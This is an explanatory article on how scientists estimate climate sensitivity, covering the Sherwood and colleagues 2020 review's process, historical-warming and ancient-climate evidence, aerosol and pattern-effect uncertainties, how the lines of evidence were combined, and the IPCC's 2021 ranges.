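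Roe and Armour (2011), in *How sensitive is climate sensitivity?*, accepted that the range narrows but argued that its skew still matters. With a standard deviation of 0.13, they put the middle of the distribution at 3.4°C and the 5th and 95th percentiles at 2.1 and 8.6°C, so the range extends four times as far above the middle as below it. Reducing that ratio to two would require a standard deviation of 0.07, and removing the skew altogether would require cutting the uncertainty about 10,000-fold. This is a weaker conclusion than the one Roe and Baker drew in 2007, because a range can be useful without being symmetrical.

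Zaliapin and Ghil (2010), in *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity*, attacked the formula itself. It assumes that each degree of warming changes Earth's heat loss by the same amount, which is only an approximation, and the approximation fails as f approaches 1. They added a term that grows with the square of the warming:

forcing = λ × warming + a × warming²

Here a measures how strongly the feedbacks change as the planet warms. When f reaches 1, λ is zero, and the new equation gives a finite warming equal to the square root of forcing divided by a. Zaliapin and Ghil concluded that the long tail came from the simplification, and that a small disturbance could produce a huge response only near a tipping point.

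How much difference this makes depends on the size of a. Roe and Armour calculated a from many published studies and found no value above 0.06. At 0.06, an f of 1 would mean about 8°C of warming. The extra term therefore cuts off the most extreme outcomes, but the upper side of the distribution is still 2.8 times as long as the lower. For the two sides to be equal, a would have to be 20 times larger. The objection is mathematically sound, but it mostly affects temperatures far above the IPCC's range.

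The skew also makes progress at the bottom of the range look smaller than it is. When the IPCC raised the lower end from 1.5 to 2°C in 2007, it made a large change in terms of feedbacks, in effect setting aside every value of f between 0.2 and 0.4. A step of the same size higher up, from 0.6 to 0.8, raises sensitivity from 3 to 6°C. The IPCC reversed the 2007 change in 2013 because lines of evidence conflicted, not because of the skew.

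Two other things helped keep the top of the range high. One was air pollution, which reflects sunlight and had hidden an unknown amount of warming. Knutti and Hegerl ran a simple climate model through the twentieth century twice, once with a sensitivity of 2°C and a total forcing of 2.5 watts per square metre in 2000, and once with a sensitivity of 6°C and a forcing of 1.4 watts per square metre. Both runs matched the observed warming about equally well. As long as nobody knew which forcing was closer to the truth, the temperature record could not rule out the higher sensitivity.

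The other was a statistical habit. Many studies began by treating every sensitivity between, say, 1 and 10°C as equally probable, then adjusted those probabilities to fit the data. Knutti and Hegerl note that this produces a longer upper tail than treating every feedback strength as equally probable. When the data are weak, the choice strongly affects the answer. dana1981 (2013) reported on the website Skeptical Science that the climate scientist James Annan had criticised the IPCC for keeping the long tail. Annan thought a value slightly under 2°C looked "a whole lot more plausible than anything above 4.5".

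Roe and Baker's forecast held in 2013, when the IPCC widened its 2007 range by lowering only the bottom. The forecast failed in 2021, when the IPCC lowered the top of the range for the first time. Roe and Armour had been more accurate. They expected any substantial progress on the upper tail to come from combining several estimates, or from comparing models with observations in more detail than a global average allows. They also warned that it would be hard to establish how independent the estimates were.

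## What do physical processes, measured warming and ancient climates each show?

In 2020 Sherwood and colleagues followed both routes to progress that Roe and Armour had suggested. Their review, by 25 scientists, grew out of a 2015 workshop at Ringberg Castle in Germany. They examined physical processes in today's climate, warming since the nineteenth century, and ancient climates, and worked out what each implies for S, the effective sensitivity they used in place of ECS. Each line of evidence needs a separate calculation and has a different weakness, and none is precise enough to determine S alone.

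### Adding up the feedbacks

Process evidence consists of observations, theory and simulations of how particular parts of the climate respond to warming. Scientists estimate the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide and the strength of each feedback, add the feedbacks together to get λ, and divide the forcing by λ.

The forcing is the easier half to estimate. Doubling carbon dioxide immediately cuts the heat escaping to space by 2.9 watts per square metre, which physicists can calculate very accurately from the wavelengths the gas absorbs. Over the next few months the stratosphere cools and radiates less, which adds 0.9 watts. Quick changes in clouds, air and land, which only general circulation models can estimate for the whole globe, add about 0.2 more. The total is 4.0 watts, with a standard deviation of 0.3.

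λ starts at 3.20 watts per square metre per degree, the extra heat that a warmer Earth would radiate if nothing else about it changed. Feedbacks that amplify warming reduce this heat loss, so they have a minus sign in the table. (Sherwood and colleagues use the opposite signs.)

| Process | Effect on λ | Standard deviation | Main source of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warmer planet radiates more heat | +3.20 | 0.10 | Theory, climate models, satellites |
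| Water vapour and lapse rate | −1.15 | 0.15 | Climate models, observations |
| Snow and ice melt | −0.30 | 0.15 | Climate models, observations |
| High clouds rise | −0.20 | 0.10 | Climate models |
| Low clouds shrink over tropical oceans | −0.25 | 0.16 | Satellites, fine-scale simulations |
| Tropical storm clouds spread less widely | +0.20 | 0.20 | Satellites |
| Clouds shrink over land | −0.08 | 0.08 | Climate models |
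| Low clouds shrink over mid-latitude oceans | −0.12 | 0.12 | Climate models, satellites |
| Low clouds near the poles change brightness | 0.00 | 0.10 | Satellites |
| Stratosphere changes | 0.00 | 0.10 | Climate models |
| Ozone, dust and sea salt change | 0.00 | 0.15 | Climate models |
| **Total (λ)** | **1.30** | **0.44** | |

The six cloud entries together take 0.45 off λ, with a standard deviation of 0.33. The rest is arithmetic:

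λ = 3.20 − 1.15 − 0.30 − 0.45 = 1.30

S = 4.0 / 1.30 = 3.1°C

Raising λ by one standard deviation gives a climate sensitivity of 2.3°C, and lowering it by the same amount gives 4.7°C. In the full calculation, which also varies the forcing, the middle 66% of the probability lies between 2.3 and 4.6°C.

The total standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the squared individual standard deviations, which assumes that the errors are independent. Water vapour and lapse rate share one row because their errors clearly are not independent. Models with a strong water vapour feedback tend to have a strong opposing lapse rate feedback, for well-understood physical reasons, so the sum is much better known than either part. Huybers had found other feedbacks that offset each other in the models, but nobody can yet explain why, so Sherwood and colleagues left this offsetting out of their calculation.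 This makes their range somewhat wider than one based on the models alone.

### Getting low clouds out of the climate models

General circulation models can only approximate the low clouds over tropical oceans, so comparing more models was unlikely to settle how those clouds respond to warming. Researchers turned to satellite observations and much finer simulations.

A large-eddy simulation covers a small patch of atmosphere with a grid about 10 metres across, fine enough to calculate the main cloud-forming motions directly. Researchers run it once under present conditions and again under those expected in a warmer climate. Warming by itself reduces low cloud, probably because more of the surrounding air mixes into it. Some accompanying changes favour cloud. The air above the cloud layer warms more than the layer itself, which forms a stronger lid over the cloud, and air sinks more slowly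 from above, which lets the layer stay deeper. In most simulations these changes only partly offset the loss of cloud, so the ocean below absorbs more sunlight.

Satellites provide a separate test of how low clouds respond to warming. These clouds adjust within hours or days when the sea beneath them or the air above them changes, so scientists can observe their response without waiting a century. They compare cloud cover across warmer and cooler weeks, seasons and years to estimate the effect of each condition separately, then multiply each effect by the change they expect in that condition under global warming.

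Sherwood and colleagues took their number from a 2017 review of such studies by Stephen Klein and colleagues, who put the local feedback at 0.3 to 1.7 watts per square metre per degree with 90% confidence. These clouds lie over about a quarter of the globe, so the central value of 1.0 contributes 0.25 to the global total. The fine-scale simulations gave a similar range. Klein's figures imply a standard deviation of 0.11 for the global value, but Sherwood and colleagues raised it to 0.16 because they had doubts about using present-day variations to predict a long-term response.

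This work still relies partly on general circulation models, which supply the future conditions that researchers feed into the fine-scale simulations and multiply by the satellite results. If the ocean warms in a different pattern from the one in the models, low clouds will respond differently. Between 1980 and 2015, low clouds increased over parts of the tropical ocean while the planet warmed.

The effects of other clouds are less certain. The tops of tropical storms spread into broad sheets called anvils, which reflect sunlight and trap heat. In 2001 Richard Lindzen and colleagues proposed that these sheets would shrink as the world warmed, letting out enough heat to strongly restrain the warming. Satellite measurements suggest some restraint, but the assessed effect of 0.20 is about a tenth of what Lindzen suggested, and zero is within one standard deviation of it. In many climate models,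 clouds near the poles became brighter and offset some of the warming. Two analyses of data from the same satellite disagreed about the direction of this effect, but both found it small, so the assessed value is zero.

### Is a feedback missing?

A sum of individual feedbacks could leave some out, such as the response of a whole type of cloud. Sherwood and colleagues therefore also looked at how the planet's total heat loss changes between warm and cool years, which should include every fast feedback, identified or not. The best studies of this kind gave a λ of 1.13 to 1.25, close to the sum of 1.30.

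That agreement is reassuring but fragile. One analysis found a λ of 1.18 for 2001–2013 but only 0.27 for 2001–2015, which adds just two years of data. Taken literally, 0.27 would imply a sensitivity of about 15°C. The error bars on the two values overlap, and Sherwood and colleagues used the method only as a check.

Sherwood and colleagues were similarly careful with emergent constraints, and left all seventeen that they reviewed out of their main calculation. An emergent constraint is a relationship, found across many climate models, between something observable today and the model's sensitivity. Scientists measure the real quantity and read off the sensitivity that goes with it. The seventeen constraints gave central estimates between 2.8 and 4.2°C, averaging 3.6°C. But anyone who searches enough variables in a few dozen models will find some that match sensitivity by chance. When researchers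 tested five earlier constraints on a newer generation of models, four had no predictive skill.

Process evidence is better at excluding low sensitivities than high ones. With everything else at its central value, a sensitivity of 2°C requires a λ of 2.0, so clouds would have to reduce warming by 0.25 watts per square metre per degree. The assessment estimates that they amplify it by 0.45, about two standard deviations away. A sensitivity of 4.5°C requires clouds to amplify warming by 0.86, only 1.2 standard deviations from the estimate. This evidence effectively rules out values below 1.5°C, but it makes values above 4.5°C merely less likely than not.

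### Measuring the warming so far

The planet has already been running an experiment of its own. The warming equation can be rearranged to estimate sensitivity from it:

S = forcing per doubling × warming / (total forcing − change in imbalance)

The subtraction removes the part of the forcing that is still heating the ocean.

Sherwood and colleagues compare 1861–1880 with 2006–2018. In the earlier period, no large volcano erupted and greenhouse gases were near pre-industrial levels. In the later period, instruments measured the heat entering the ocean fairly well.

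| Input | Central value | 5–95% range | How scientists obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming | 1.03°C | 0.89 to 1.17 | Thermometers, with corrections for gaps |
| Total forcing | 1.83 watts | −0.03 to 2.71 | Calculations for each gas and pollutant |
| Change in imbalance | 0.6 watts | 0.3 to 0.9 | Ocean measurements today, models for the 1800s |
| Forcing per doubling | 4.0 watts | 3.5 to 4.5 | As in the process evidence |

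Putting in the central values gives:

S = 4.0 × 1.03 / (1.83 − 0.6) = 3.3°C

This answer is less certain than it looks because the range for total forcing is very wide. The uncertainty comes mainly from aerosols, not greenhouse gases. Aerosols are fine particles in air pollution that have offset some of the warming. Nobody measured them in the nineteenth century, and their effect on clouds is still hard to measure.

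Everything except aerosols adds up to a forcing of roughly 3.0 watts. Holding the other inputs at their central values shows how much depends on the pollution:

| Aerosol forcing | Total forcing | Implied sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.7°C |
| −0.8 | 2.2 | 2.6°C |
| −1.6 | 1.4 | 5.2°C |
| −2.0 | 1.0 | 10.3°C |
| −2.4 | 0.6 | No finite answer |

The aerosol estimate peaks near −0.8, so the most likely sensitivity from this calculation is 2.5°C rather than 3.3°C. But the 5–95% aerosol range extends from −0.37 to −3.15, past the point where the formula breaks down.

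Other choices give lower estimates and narrower ranges. With the aerosol estimate from the 2013 IPCC report, the same formula gives a median of 2.5°C and a 5–95% range of 1.7–5.1°C. In 2018 Nicholas Lewis and Judith Curry used higher forcing and less warming and got 1.5°C, with a range of about 1.1–2.5°C. Scientists can also use the timing and geography of the warming to separate the effect of greenhouse gases from that of pollution, so the result depends less on aerosol estimates. One such analysis gave 1.3–3.1°C.

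Sherwood and colleagues knew of these results but still preferred the wide aerosol range because it comes from the physics of particles and clouds. A range chosen to match the observed warming would make the argument circular. They also wanted to avoid assumptions about exactly where and when pollution had acted. Their choice seems defensible, but the studies of timing and geography suggest that the strongest aerosol values don't fit the temperature record well. The historical evidence may therefore constrain the high end of climate sensitivity a little more than their calculation allows.

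### The pattern effect

The amount of heat Earth loses per degree of warming depends on where the surface warms, which is called the pattern effect. This amount will therefore probably differ in future from what it has been since the nineteenth century, but the estimates above rely on it staying the same.

The tropical Pacific shows how this works. In the west, warm moist air rises deep into the atmosphere. When the sea there warms, the heat spreads at high altitude across the tropics, where it escapes easily to space. The spreading heat also strengthens the layer of warm air above the cooler eastern Pacific, which favours low cloud that reflects sunlight. In the east, air sinks, so extra heat from the sea stays near the surface, weakens the warm layer's capping effect and breaks up the cloud. A degree of warming in the west therefore makes the planet shed much more energy than a degree in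 the east.

Between 1980 and 2015 the western Pacific warmed markedly, while the eastern Pacific hardly warmed and the Southern Ocean also lagged. Cold water wells up in the two lagging regions and delays their warming, but climate models, theory and evidence from ancient climates all suggest that both will eventually catch up. Warming there tends to reduce λ, the planet's heat loss per degree. When these regions catch up, λ will fall and the planet will warm more than past warming would lead us to expect.

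To put a number on this, researchers gave six atmospheric models the sea temperatures that ships, buoys and satellites had actually recorded. The models behaved as though sensitivity were between 1.6 and 2.1°C. In simulations with quadrupled carbon dioxide, the same models had sensitivities of 2.4 to 4.6°C. On average, λ was 0.6 higher under the historical pattern than under the long-term one. Sherwood and colleagues settled on a difference of 0.5, with a 5–95% range of 0 to 1.0. Starting from the most likely historical value of 2.5°C, the correction goes like this:

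historical λ = 4.0 / 2.5 = 1.6

long-term λ = 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1

S = 4.0 / 1.1 = 3.6°C

The full calculation gives 3.8°C as the most likely value. With no pattern effect, the answer would stay at 2.5°C, and with a pattern effect of 1.0, it would be 6.7°C.

The main objection is that models which simulate their own sea temperatures generally fail to reproduce the pattern of warming since 1980. These models also give a much smaller correction of about 0.2, for a sensitivity of 2.9°C. If they cannot explain the past pattern, it is reasonable to doubt the future pattern they project. A cool eastern Pacific may be a lasting response to carbon dioxide, in which case the correction should be small. Sherwood and colleagues think this improbable, because the recent pattern resembles known natural fluctuations and because the eastern Pacific warmed more than the west in ancient warm climates. Satellite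 records also support the link between sea temperature patterns and cloud cover. The researchers are confident about the direction of the correction but much less confident about its size.

After this correction, measured warming barely limits how high sensitivity could be. Sherwood and colleagues began by treating every value from 0 to 20°C as equally probable, and the historical evidence left a 5–95% range of 2.8–18.6°C. The upper figure mostly reflects their choice of 20°C as the maximum.

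The pattern effect seems to be only part of the reason the historical record is so uninformative about sensitivity, although Cooper (2024) gives it as the reason in slides on using the last ice age to estimate sensitivity. When Sherwood and colleagues halved their uncertainty about the pattern effect, the range barely moved, to 2.9–18.5°C. Aerosols alone had already left the upper limit poorly constrained. Before any pattern correction, it was 16.1°C with the newer aerosol estimate and 7.5°C with the one from 2013.

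The lower bound on sensitivity is much better constrained. The planet has already warmed by about 1°C, under a forcing almost certainly smaller than that from a doubling of CO2, and it has not finished responding. A sensitivity of 1.5°C or less is very hard to reconcile with that. Even 2°C would require aerosols to have had almost no effect, or a weak aerosol effect together with a weaker pattern effect than expected.

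### The last ice age

The ocean is still warming today, but during ancient cold or warm periods that lasted thousands of years, the planet had time to settle, so scientists can leave the energy imbalance out of the equation. The temperature changes were also several times larger than the warming since 1861. However, scientists have to infer the temperatures from indirect evidence such as the chemistry of fossil shells.

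The most useful case is the Last Glacial Maximum, the coldest part of the last ice age, between 19,000 and 23,000 years ago. Estimates of the cooling range from about 3 to 7°C, and Sherwood and colleagues use 5°C, with a standard deviation of 1°C. Carbon dioxide was at about 190 parts per million, compared with 284 in 1850. The ice-age figure, which Charney's group did not have, comes from bubbles of ancient air in Antarctic ice.

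Carbon dioxide was only part of the cause. Great ice sheets reflected sunlight, bare ground replaced forest, and the air held more dust. Because ECS leaves out ice-sheet changes, Sherwood and colleagues count the ice as a forcing and not as a feedback. The contributions to the cooling, in watts per square metre, were:

- **Ice sheets:** 3.2
- **Carbon dioxide:** 2.28
- **Vegetation:** 1.1
- **Dust:** 1.0
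- **Methane:** 0.57
- **Nitrous oxide:** 0.28

They add up to 8.43, with a standard deviation of 2. The simplest estimate is then:

S = 4.0 × 5 / 8.43 = 2.4°C

The ice-age estimate needs two corrections. Most studies suggest that a cold planet sheds more heat per degree than a warm one, so the ice age probably understates today's sensitivity. The second correction lowers the estimate slightly, because a climate that has fully settled shows a bit more temperature change than S. After both corrections, the most likely value is 2.5°C.

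Sherwood and colleagues consider this the strongest evidence against a sensitivity above 4.5°C. If S were 4.5°C, a forcing of 8.43 watts would, without further correction, have cooled the planet by 9.5°C, far more than any of the estimates. Their correction for cold climates reduces this to about 7°C, at the extreme end of the range consistent with the traces. For a sensitivity of 6°C, the corrected cooling is about 8°C.

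The ice age is better evidence here than recent warming because its large forcings all pushed towards cold. Since the nineteenth century, greenhouse gases have warmed the planet while aerosols have cooled it, and the two partly cancel, so the net forcing could be close to zero. For the ice age, estimates of the forcing from ice sheets or dust may be off by a watt or two per square metre, but lower greenhouse gas levels alone account for about 3, so no plausible error would reduce the total to zero.

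The glacial evidence doesn't rule out a sensitivity of 6°C, which would fit if the world was 7°C colder and ice sheets, dust and vegetation together contributed only about 2 watts per square metre, less than half the usual estimate. Sherwood and colleagues find that 6°C fits the glacial evidence about a third as well as the best value does. A rough calculation from the bell curve for λ gives about the same ratio for the process evidence. The ice age also shows how the whole planet responded, including the effect of any feedback that nobody thought to list.

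A low sensitivity fits the evidence less well. If S were 1°C and the cooling only 3°C, the ice sheets would need to have contributed about 8 watts per square meter, at least twice the typical estimate.

### Where the ice-age ocean cooled

The pattern effect should apply to ancient climates too. Sherwood and colleagues left it out in 2020 because there were few reliable maps of past temperature and few studies of the question. Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2024) estimated it in *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates*. They combined traces of past climate with model simulations to reconstruct where the glacial world had cooled, then used atmospheric models to calculate how much energy the planet would shed under that pattern.

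During the ice age, ice sheets especially cooled the regions outside the tropics, where feedbacks amplify temperature changes. Cooper and colleagues found that each watt of glacial forcing therefore had a larger effect on temperature than a watt of forcing from carbon dioxide would have today. Accounting for this pattern effect lowers the estimate of modern sensitivity based on ice-age cooling, but raises the estimate based on recent warming.

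From the glacial evidence alone, Cooper and colleagues estimated ECS at 2.4°C, with a 66% range of 1.7–3.5°C and a 5–95% range of 1.4–5.0°C. When they added the other lines of evidence, their estimate was 2.9°C, with a 5–95% range of 2.1–4.1°C. They write in Carbon Brief's *Guest post* that this range is around 30% narrower than the IPCC's very likely range of 2–5°C, and nearly all of the difference is at the upper end.

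The result depends on an accurate map of glacial temperatures and on atmospheric models that respond correctly to it, so better measurements of the glacial cold would help. In *Global ocean cooling of 2.3°C during the last glacial maximum*, Seltzer, Davidson and colleagues (2024) estimated ocean temperature from inert gases in the ancient atmosphere. Cold water dissolves more of these gases, which leaves less in the air. They found that the ocean was 2.27°C colder than before industrialisation, give or take 0.46°C. This estimate has the advantage of not depending on fossil shells, but it is an average over the full depth of the ocean, so it cannot be put straight into a formula that needs the cooling at the surface.

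### Warmer worlds than today's

Past warm periods are useful comparisons because the planet is heading towards one. The most recent with carbon dioxide near today's level was the mid-Pliocene, 3.0 to 3.3 million years ago. Sherwood and colleagues estimate that it was 3°C warmer than pre-industrial times, with a standard deviation of 1°C, and that carbon dioxide was at 375 parts per million, give or take 25. No ice core reaches back that far, so scientists infer the carbon dioxide level mainly from boron in fossil shells.

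A rise from 284 to 375 parts per million is 0.40 of a doubling. Methane and nitrous oxide probably added 40% to the forcing. Smaller ice sheets and different vegetation increased the warming by perhaps another half, and this has to come out of an estimate of S:

0.40 × 1.4 × 1.5 = 0.84 of a doubling

3 / 0.84 = 3.6°C

Adjusting for the difference between a settled climate and S lowers this to 3.4°C, and the full calculation gives a most likely value of 3.2°C.

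The Pliocene does little to exclude high sensitivity because carbon dioxide levels may have been low. Some estimates are as low as 330 to 350 parts per million. If ice sheets and vegetation added no warming, the period's 3°C of warming would imply a sensitivity of about 6.5°C at 350 parts per million and 9°C at 330. Sherwood and colleagues consider such a low forcing unlikely, but a sensitivity of 6°C still fits the Pliocene evidence about 40% as well as the best value does.

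During the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum, about 56 million years ago, a huge release of carbon warmed an already hot planet by roughly 5°C in less than 20,000 years. Carbon dioxide may have risen from about 900 to 2,400 parts per million, or 1.4 doublings. The same allowance for other gases raises that to about two doublings, which implies a sensitivity of around 2.5°C per doubling. The most likely value in the full calculation is close to 2°C.

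That roughly agrees with the rest, but Sherwood and colleagues left it out of their final estimate. The continents were in different places, and nobody knows how strong the feedbacks were in such a warm world. The researchers called their own allowance for this arbitrary. Scientists also study this period with much the same chemical methods as the Pliocene, so an error in one estimate could easily recur in the other.

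The ice age and the Pliocene together suggest a sensitivity between 1.5 and 5°C, with the best fit near 2.5°C. The largest uncertainties are the ice sheets and dust for the ice age and greenhouse gases for the Pliocene, so a mistake about one period need not affect the estimate from the other.

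## How were the three lines of evidence combined into a narrower range?

In the IPCC's 2013 report, the lines of evidence appeared to conflict, because estimates of sensitivity based on recent warming were lower than those from models. Members of the 2020 review team recall in Carbon Brief's *Why low-end 'climate sensitivity' can now be ruled out* (2020) that this worried them, even though the ranges overlapped.

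In March 2015, just over thirty experts met for a week at Ringberg Castle to look for the cause. According to the meeting's report, *Ringberg15* (Stevens, Abe-Ouchi and colleagues, 2015), the organisers deliberately invited people with very different views. Nicholas Lewis, who later published the estimate of 1.5°C with Judith Curry, spoke on pitfalls in estimating sensitivity. Bjorn Stevens, one of the organisers, titled his talk "Some (not yet entirely convincing) reasons why 2.0 < ECS < 3.5". A few participants thought the study of feedbacks could not yet rule out 1.5°C or 6°C.

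The workshop participants asked for a full assessment by 2019, the fortieth anniversary of the Charney report. The assessment appeared a year late, after four years of work. Twelve of its 25 authors had contributed to the workshop.

Sherwood and colleagues first had to agree on what they were estimating. Most climate scientists understand only one or two kinds of evidence well, and specialists had sometimes used "climate sensitivity" for slightly different quantities. The team suspected that these differences in definition caused some of the apparent conflicts, so they converted all three lines of evidence into estimates of S, the effective sensitivity.

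### What would have to be true?

Before calculating any probabilities, the team used a method that Stevens had published with three co-authors in 2016. They listed everything that would have to be true for an extreme value of S to fit all the evidence, and called each list a "storyline".

| Evidence | For S of about 1.5°C or less | For S above 4.5°C |
|---|---|---|
| Physical processes | Low clouds restrain warming, or another type of cloud does so strongly | Clouds amplify warming more than satellites and fine-scale simulations suggest |
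| Recent warming | Air pollution had almost no cooling effect, or the oceans will warm far more unevenly than expected | Pollution cooled the planet about as much as is plausible, or the pattern effect is very large |
| Ancient climates | The Pliocene was less warm and the ice age less cold than the traces indicate, or feedbacks change greatly between climates | Ice sheets and dust cooled the ice-age world much less than expected, or feedbacks were much weaker in the cold |

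For an extreme value to be correct, the condition in every row of its column has to hold. Even if recent warming allows a sensitivity of 5°C, that value is not probable if evidence from the ice age counts strongly against it and other values fit both. The table is also useful to a reader who distrusts the later probability calculations, because it shows which facts to argue about.

### Why independence matters so much

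The storylines leave open how improbable three such coincidences are together. Suppose someone wants to know whether S is above 4.5°C, and begins with even odds. A first line of evidence is three times as likely to turn up if S is below 4.5°C as if it is above. By Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the odds are now 3 to 1 against a high value. Two more lines of the same strength, with separate errors, multiply the odds again:

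3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1 against, or a 4% chance of a high value

Now suppose that two of the lines depend entirely on the same doubtful measurement. The second of them adds nothing to the first, so it drops out of the multiplication:

3 × 3 = 9 to 1 against, or a 10% chance

If all three lines depend on that measurement, the odds go back to 3 to 1, and the chance of a high value rises sevenfold, from 1 in 28 to 1 in 4. The rise comes only from the shared error, since each line is as convincing on its own as it was before.

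Sherwood and colleagues make the same point with thermometers. If a thermometer has a typical error of 2°C, a second reading from a different kind of instrument reduces the combined error to 1.4°C, but a second reading from the same thermometer leaves it at 2°C. With two thermometers from the same manufacturer, the combined error depends on why that manufacturer's thermometers go wrong.

The result also depends on the starting assumption, which statisticians call a prior. Someone who treats every sensitivity from 0 to 20°C as equally probable starts with odds of about 3.4 to 1 in favour of a value above 4.5°C. Evidence of 27 to 1 against such a value reduces its probability to 11%, while evidence of 9 to 1 reduces it only to 28%. The prior has more influence when the evidence is weak or the errors are shared.

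### The search for shared errors

General circulation models were an obvious possible source of shared error, because Sherwood and colleagues used them in all three lines of evidence. The models help to estimate feedbacks, supply most of the pattern-effect correction to recent warming, and help to estimate the forcing in ancient climates. The team argues that each use depends on a different aspect of the models. Cloud feedbacks concern the response to average warming, while the pattern effect concerns regional departures from that average. Models with high values for one do not have noticeably high or low values for the other.

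The team then asked how errors that could affect more than one line of evidence would push each estimate. Some would largely cancel. For example, if scientists have misjudged how strongly aerosols (airborne particles) cool the planet, the mistake should push the estimate from recent warming one way and the ice-age estimate the other, since aerosols counteracted the recent warming but added to the ice-age cold. Because aerosols are complicated, the team also tried extreme cases in which the errors did or didn't cancel, and the result changed only modestly.

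Errors that push two lines of evidence in the same direction are more serious. Huybers's work points to one that may exist. If modellers discarded models that disagreed with past warming, the feedbacks in the remaining models partly duplicate the evidence from the temperature record. Sherwood and colleagues reply that satellites and fine-scale simulations separately support the main feedbacks, and that their aerosol estimate does not use the temperature record. Their reply is weaker for the rise of high clouds and for clouds over land, where climate models supplied most of the numbers.

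The candidate that worried them most was a lasting cool patch in the eastern Pacific caused by carbon dioxide itself. Such a patch would make the pattern correction to recent warming too large. It would also mean that the models are missing something that limits warming, so the process estimate would be too high.

To see how much this matters, the team assumed that half the variance in the pattern correction was common to both lines. Using only those two lines, the 5–95% range widened from 2.2–6.9°C to 2.1–7.4°C. The change is small because most of the uncertainty in each line is independent of the other. By a rough calculation from the team's figures, the standard deviation of λ rises from 0.34 to 0.37 watts per square metre per degree. If the lines shared all of the variance in the pattern correction, it would be about 0.40, still a little lower than the 0.44 from process evidence alone.

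This test somewhat understates the problem because it treats the shared error as equally likely to raise or lower the estimates. A permanently cool eastern Pacific would make both estimates too high. That would mainly cast doubt on the low end of the range, where the 2020 review did most of its narrowing.

Researchers can't test for errors they haven't thought of, but Sherwood and colleagues argue that only clouds could supply a large unknown feedback, and that such a feedback would also have affected past climates. It could have gone unnoticed only if something else unexpected and unrelated had masked it.

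### How far does the range move?

Combining all the evidence gave a median for S of 3.1°C, a 66% range of 2.6–3.9°C and a 5–95% range of 2.3–4.7°C. The team called this its baseline and repeated the calculation with different inputs.

| Calculation | 66% range | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.6–3.9°C | 2.3–4.7°C |
| Without recent warming | 2.3–3.7°C | 2.0–4.6°C |
| Without ancient warm periods | 2.5–4.0°C | 2.2–5.1°C |
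| Without the ice age | 2.6–4.1°C | 2.3–5.1°C |
| Without any ancient climates | 2.6–4.6°C | 2.2–6.4°C |
| Without process evidence | 2.4–4.1°C | 2.0–5.2°C |
| Larger allowance for surprises | 2.5–4.0°C | 2.2–4.9°C |
| Emergent constraints added | 2.7–4.0°C | 2.4–4.8°C |
| Every S equally probable at the start | 2.8–4.5°C | 2.4–5.7°C |
| Same start, without process evidence | 2.8–5.2°C | 2.3–6.9°C |

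The team considered some of these tests plausible alternatives, namely dropping the evidence from recent warming, the ice age or the warm periods, or changing the prior. Under those alternatives, the 66% range stays within 2.3–4.5°C and the 5–95% range within 2.0–5.7°C. The team did not consider it plausible to drop all the process evidence, since that would mean giving up much of the physics of climate.

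Carbon Brief's article says that 2.0–5.7°C covers the results when any one line of evidence is left out. That is not quite right, because the upper end reaches 6.4°C without the evidence from ancient climates. The lower end is much more robust and stays at or above 2.0°C in every row of the table.

Changing the prior shifts the upper end of the range more than leaving out the ice age evidence does. In the baseline, the team treated every strength of each feedback as equally probable, which makes every value of λ equally probable. With a forcing of 4 watts per square metre, sensitivities from 2 to 4°C correspond to λ between 1 and 2, and sensitivities from 4 to 8°C to λ between 0.5 and 1. The baseline prior therefore makes 4–8°C half as probable as 2–4°C, whereas a prior that treats every sensitivity as equally probable makes 4–8°C twice as probable as 2–4°C.

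Sherwood and colleagues prefer the baseline because the alternative, which treats every sensitivity as equally probable, assumes from the outset that the feedbacks tend to offset one another. Learning something about melting ice would then also change one's view of clouds, and they know of no reason to assume such a link in advance. It's a good argument, but they concede that scientists have not agreed on a prior and that this disagreement remains one of the main reasons results differ.

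Nearly all of the narrowing since 2013 came from raising the bottom of the range. In the baseline, the chance that S is below 1.5°C is negligible and the chance that it is above 4.5°C is 7%, though the chance of exceeding 4.5°C rises to 18% in the least favourable of the plausible tests. The baseline chance that S lies within the 1979 range is therefore 93%, compared with the even chance that Charney reportedly had in mind.

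### The IPCC's version

In 2021 the IPCC gave a best estimate for ECS of 3°C, a likely range of 2.5–4°C and a very likely range of 2–5°C. It considered the same principles for combining the evidence, but set the limits by judgement instead of multiplying probabilities. As in earlier reports, it gave the figures to the nearest half degree.

They started with the very likely range. Process evidence and recent warming both supported a lower limit of 2°C. For the likely range they had incomplete information, so they placed each limit about halfway between the best estimate and the very likely limit:

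(3 + 2) / 2 = 2.5°C

(3 + 5) / 2 = 4°C

The rule is crude but does little harm. Applied to the 2020 baseline, it gives 2.7–3.9°C, almost the same as the calculated 66% range.

The upper limit of 5°C was harder to justify, as the separate assessments of each line show.

| Evidence | Central estimate | About a 5% chance of a lower value | About a 5% chance of a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical processes | 3.4°C | 2.1°C | 7.7°C |
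| Recent warming | 2.5–3.5°C | 1.6°C | No limit given |
| Ancient climates | 3.3–3.4°C | No limit given | 8°C |
| Emergent constraints | 2.4–3.3°C | 1.5°C | 5°C |
| **Combined** | **3°C** | **2°C** | **5°C** |

Sherwood and colleagues had left emergent constraints, which are statistical relationships across models, out of their baseline. These were the only line of evidence that gave an upper limit as low as 5°C by itself. The IPCC added them as a fourth line of evidence but kept only seven studies, all based on temperature or the energy budget over most or all of the globe, such as warming since the 1970s or cooling after the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo. It excluded constraints based on low clouds or other features of today's climate, because these assume that the models get every other feedback right. Many of the excluded low-cloud studies had given higher estimates, of 3.5–4°C.

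Several of the studies the IPCC kept put the 95th percentile as low as 4°C, and combining them as independent evidence would have produced a very narrow range. The IPCC instead widened the range to 1.5–5°C, because the studies reuse many of the same models and the method is new enough that it may have undiscovered biases. As a check, the IPCC noted that the 2020 calculation also reached roughly 5°C without any emergent constraints.

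The IPCC range looks wider than the 2020 one partly because it describes a different quantity. For ECS, the 2020 team's ranges were 2.6–4.1°C and 2.2–4.9°C. Rounded to the nearest half degree, these match the IPCC's 2.5–4°C and 2–5°C, although the IPCC derived its ranges differently.

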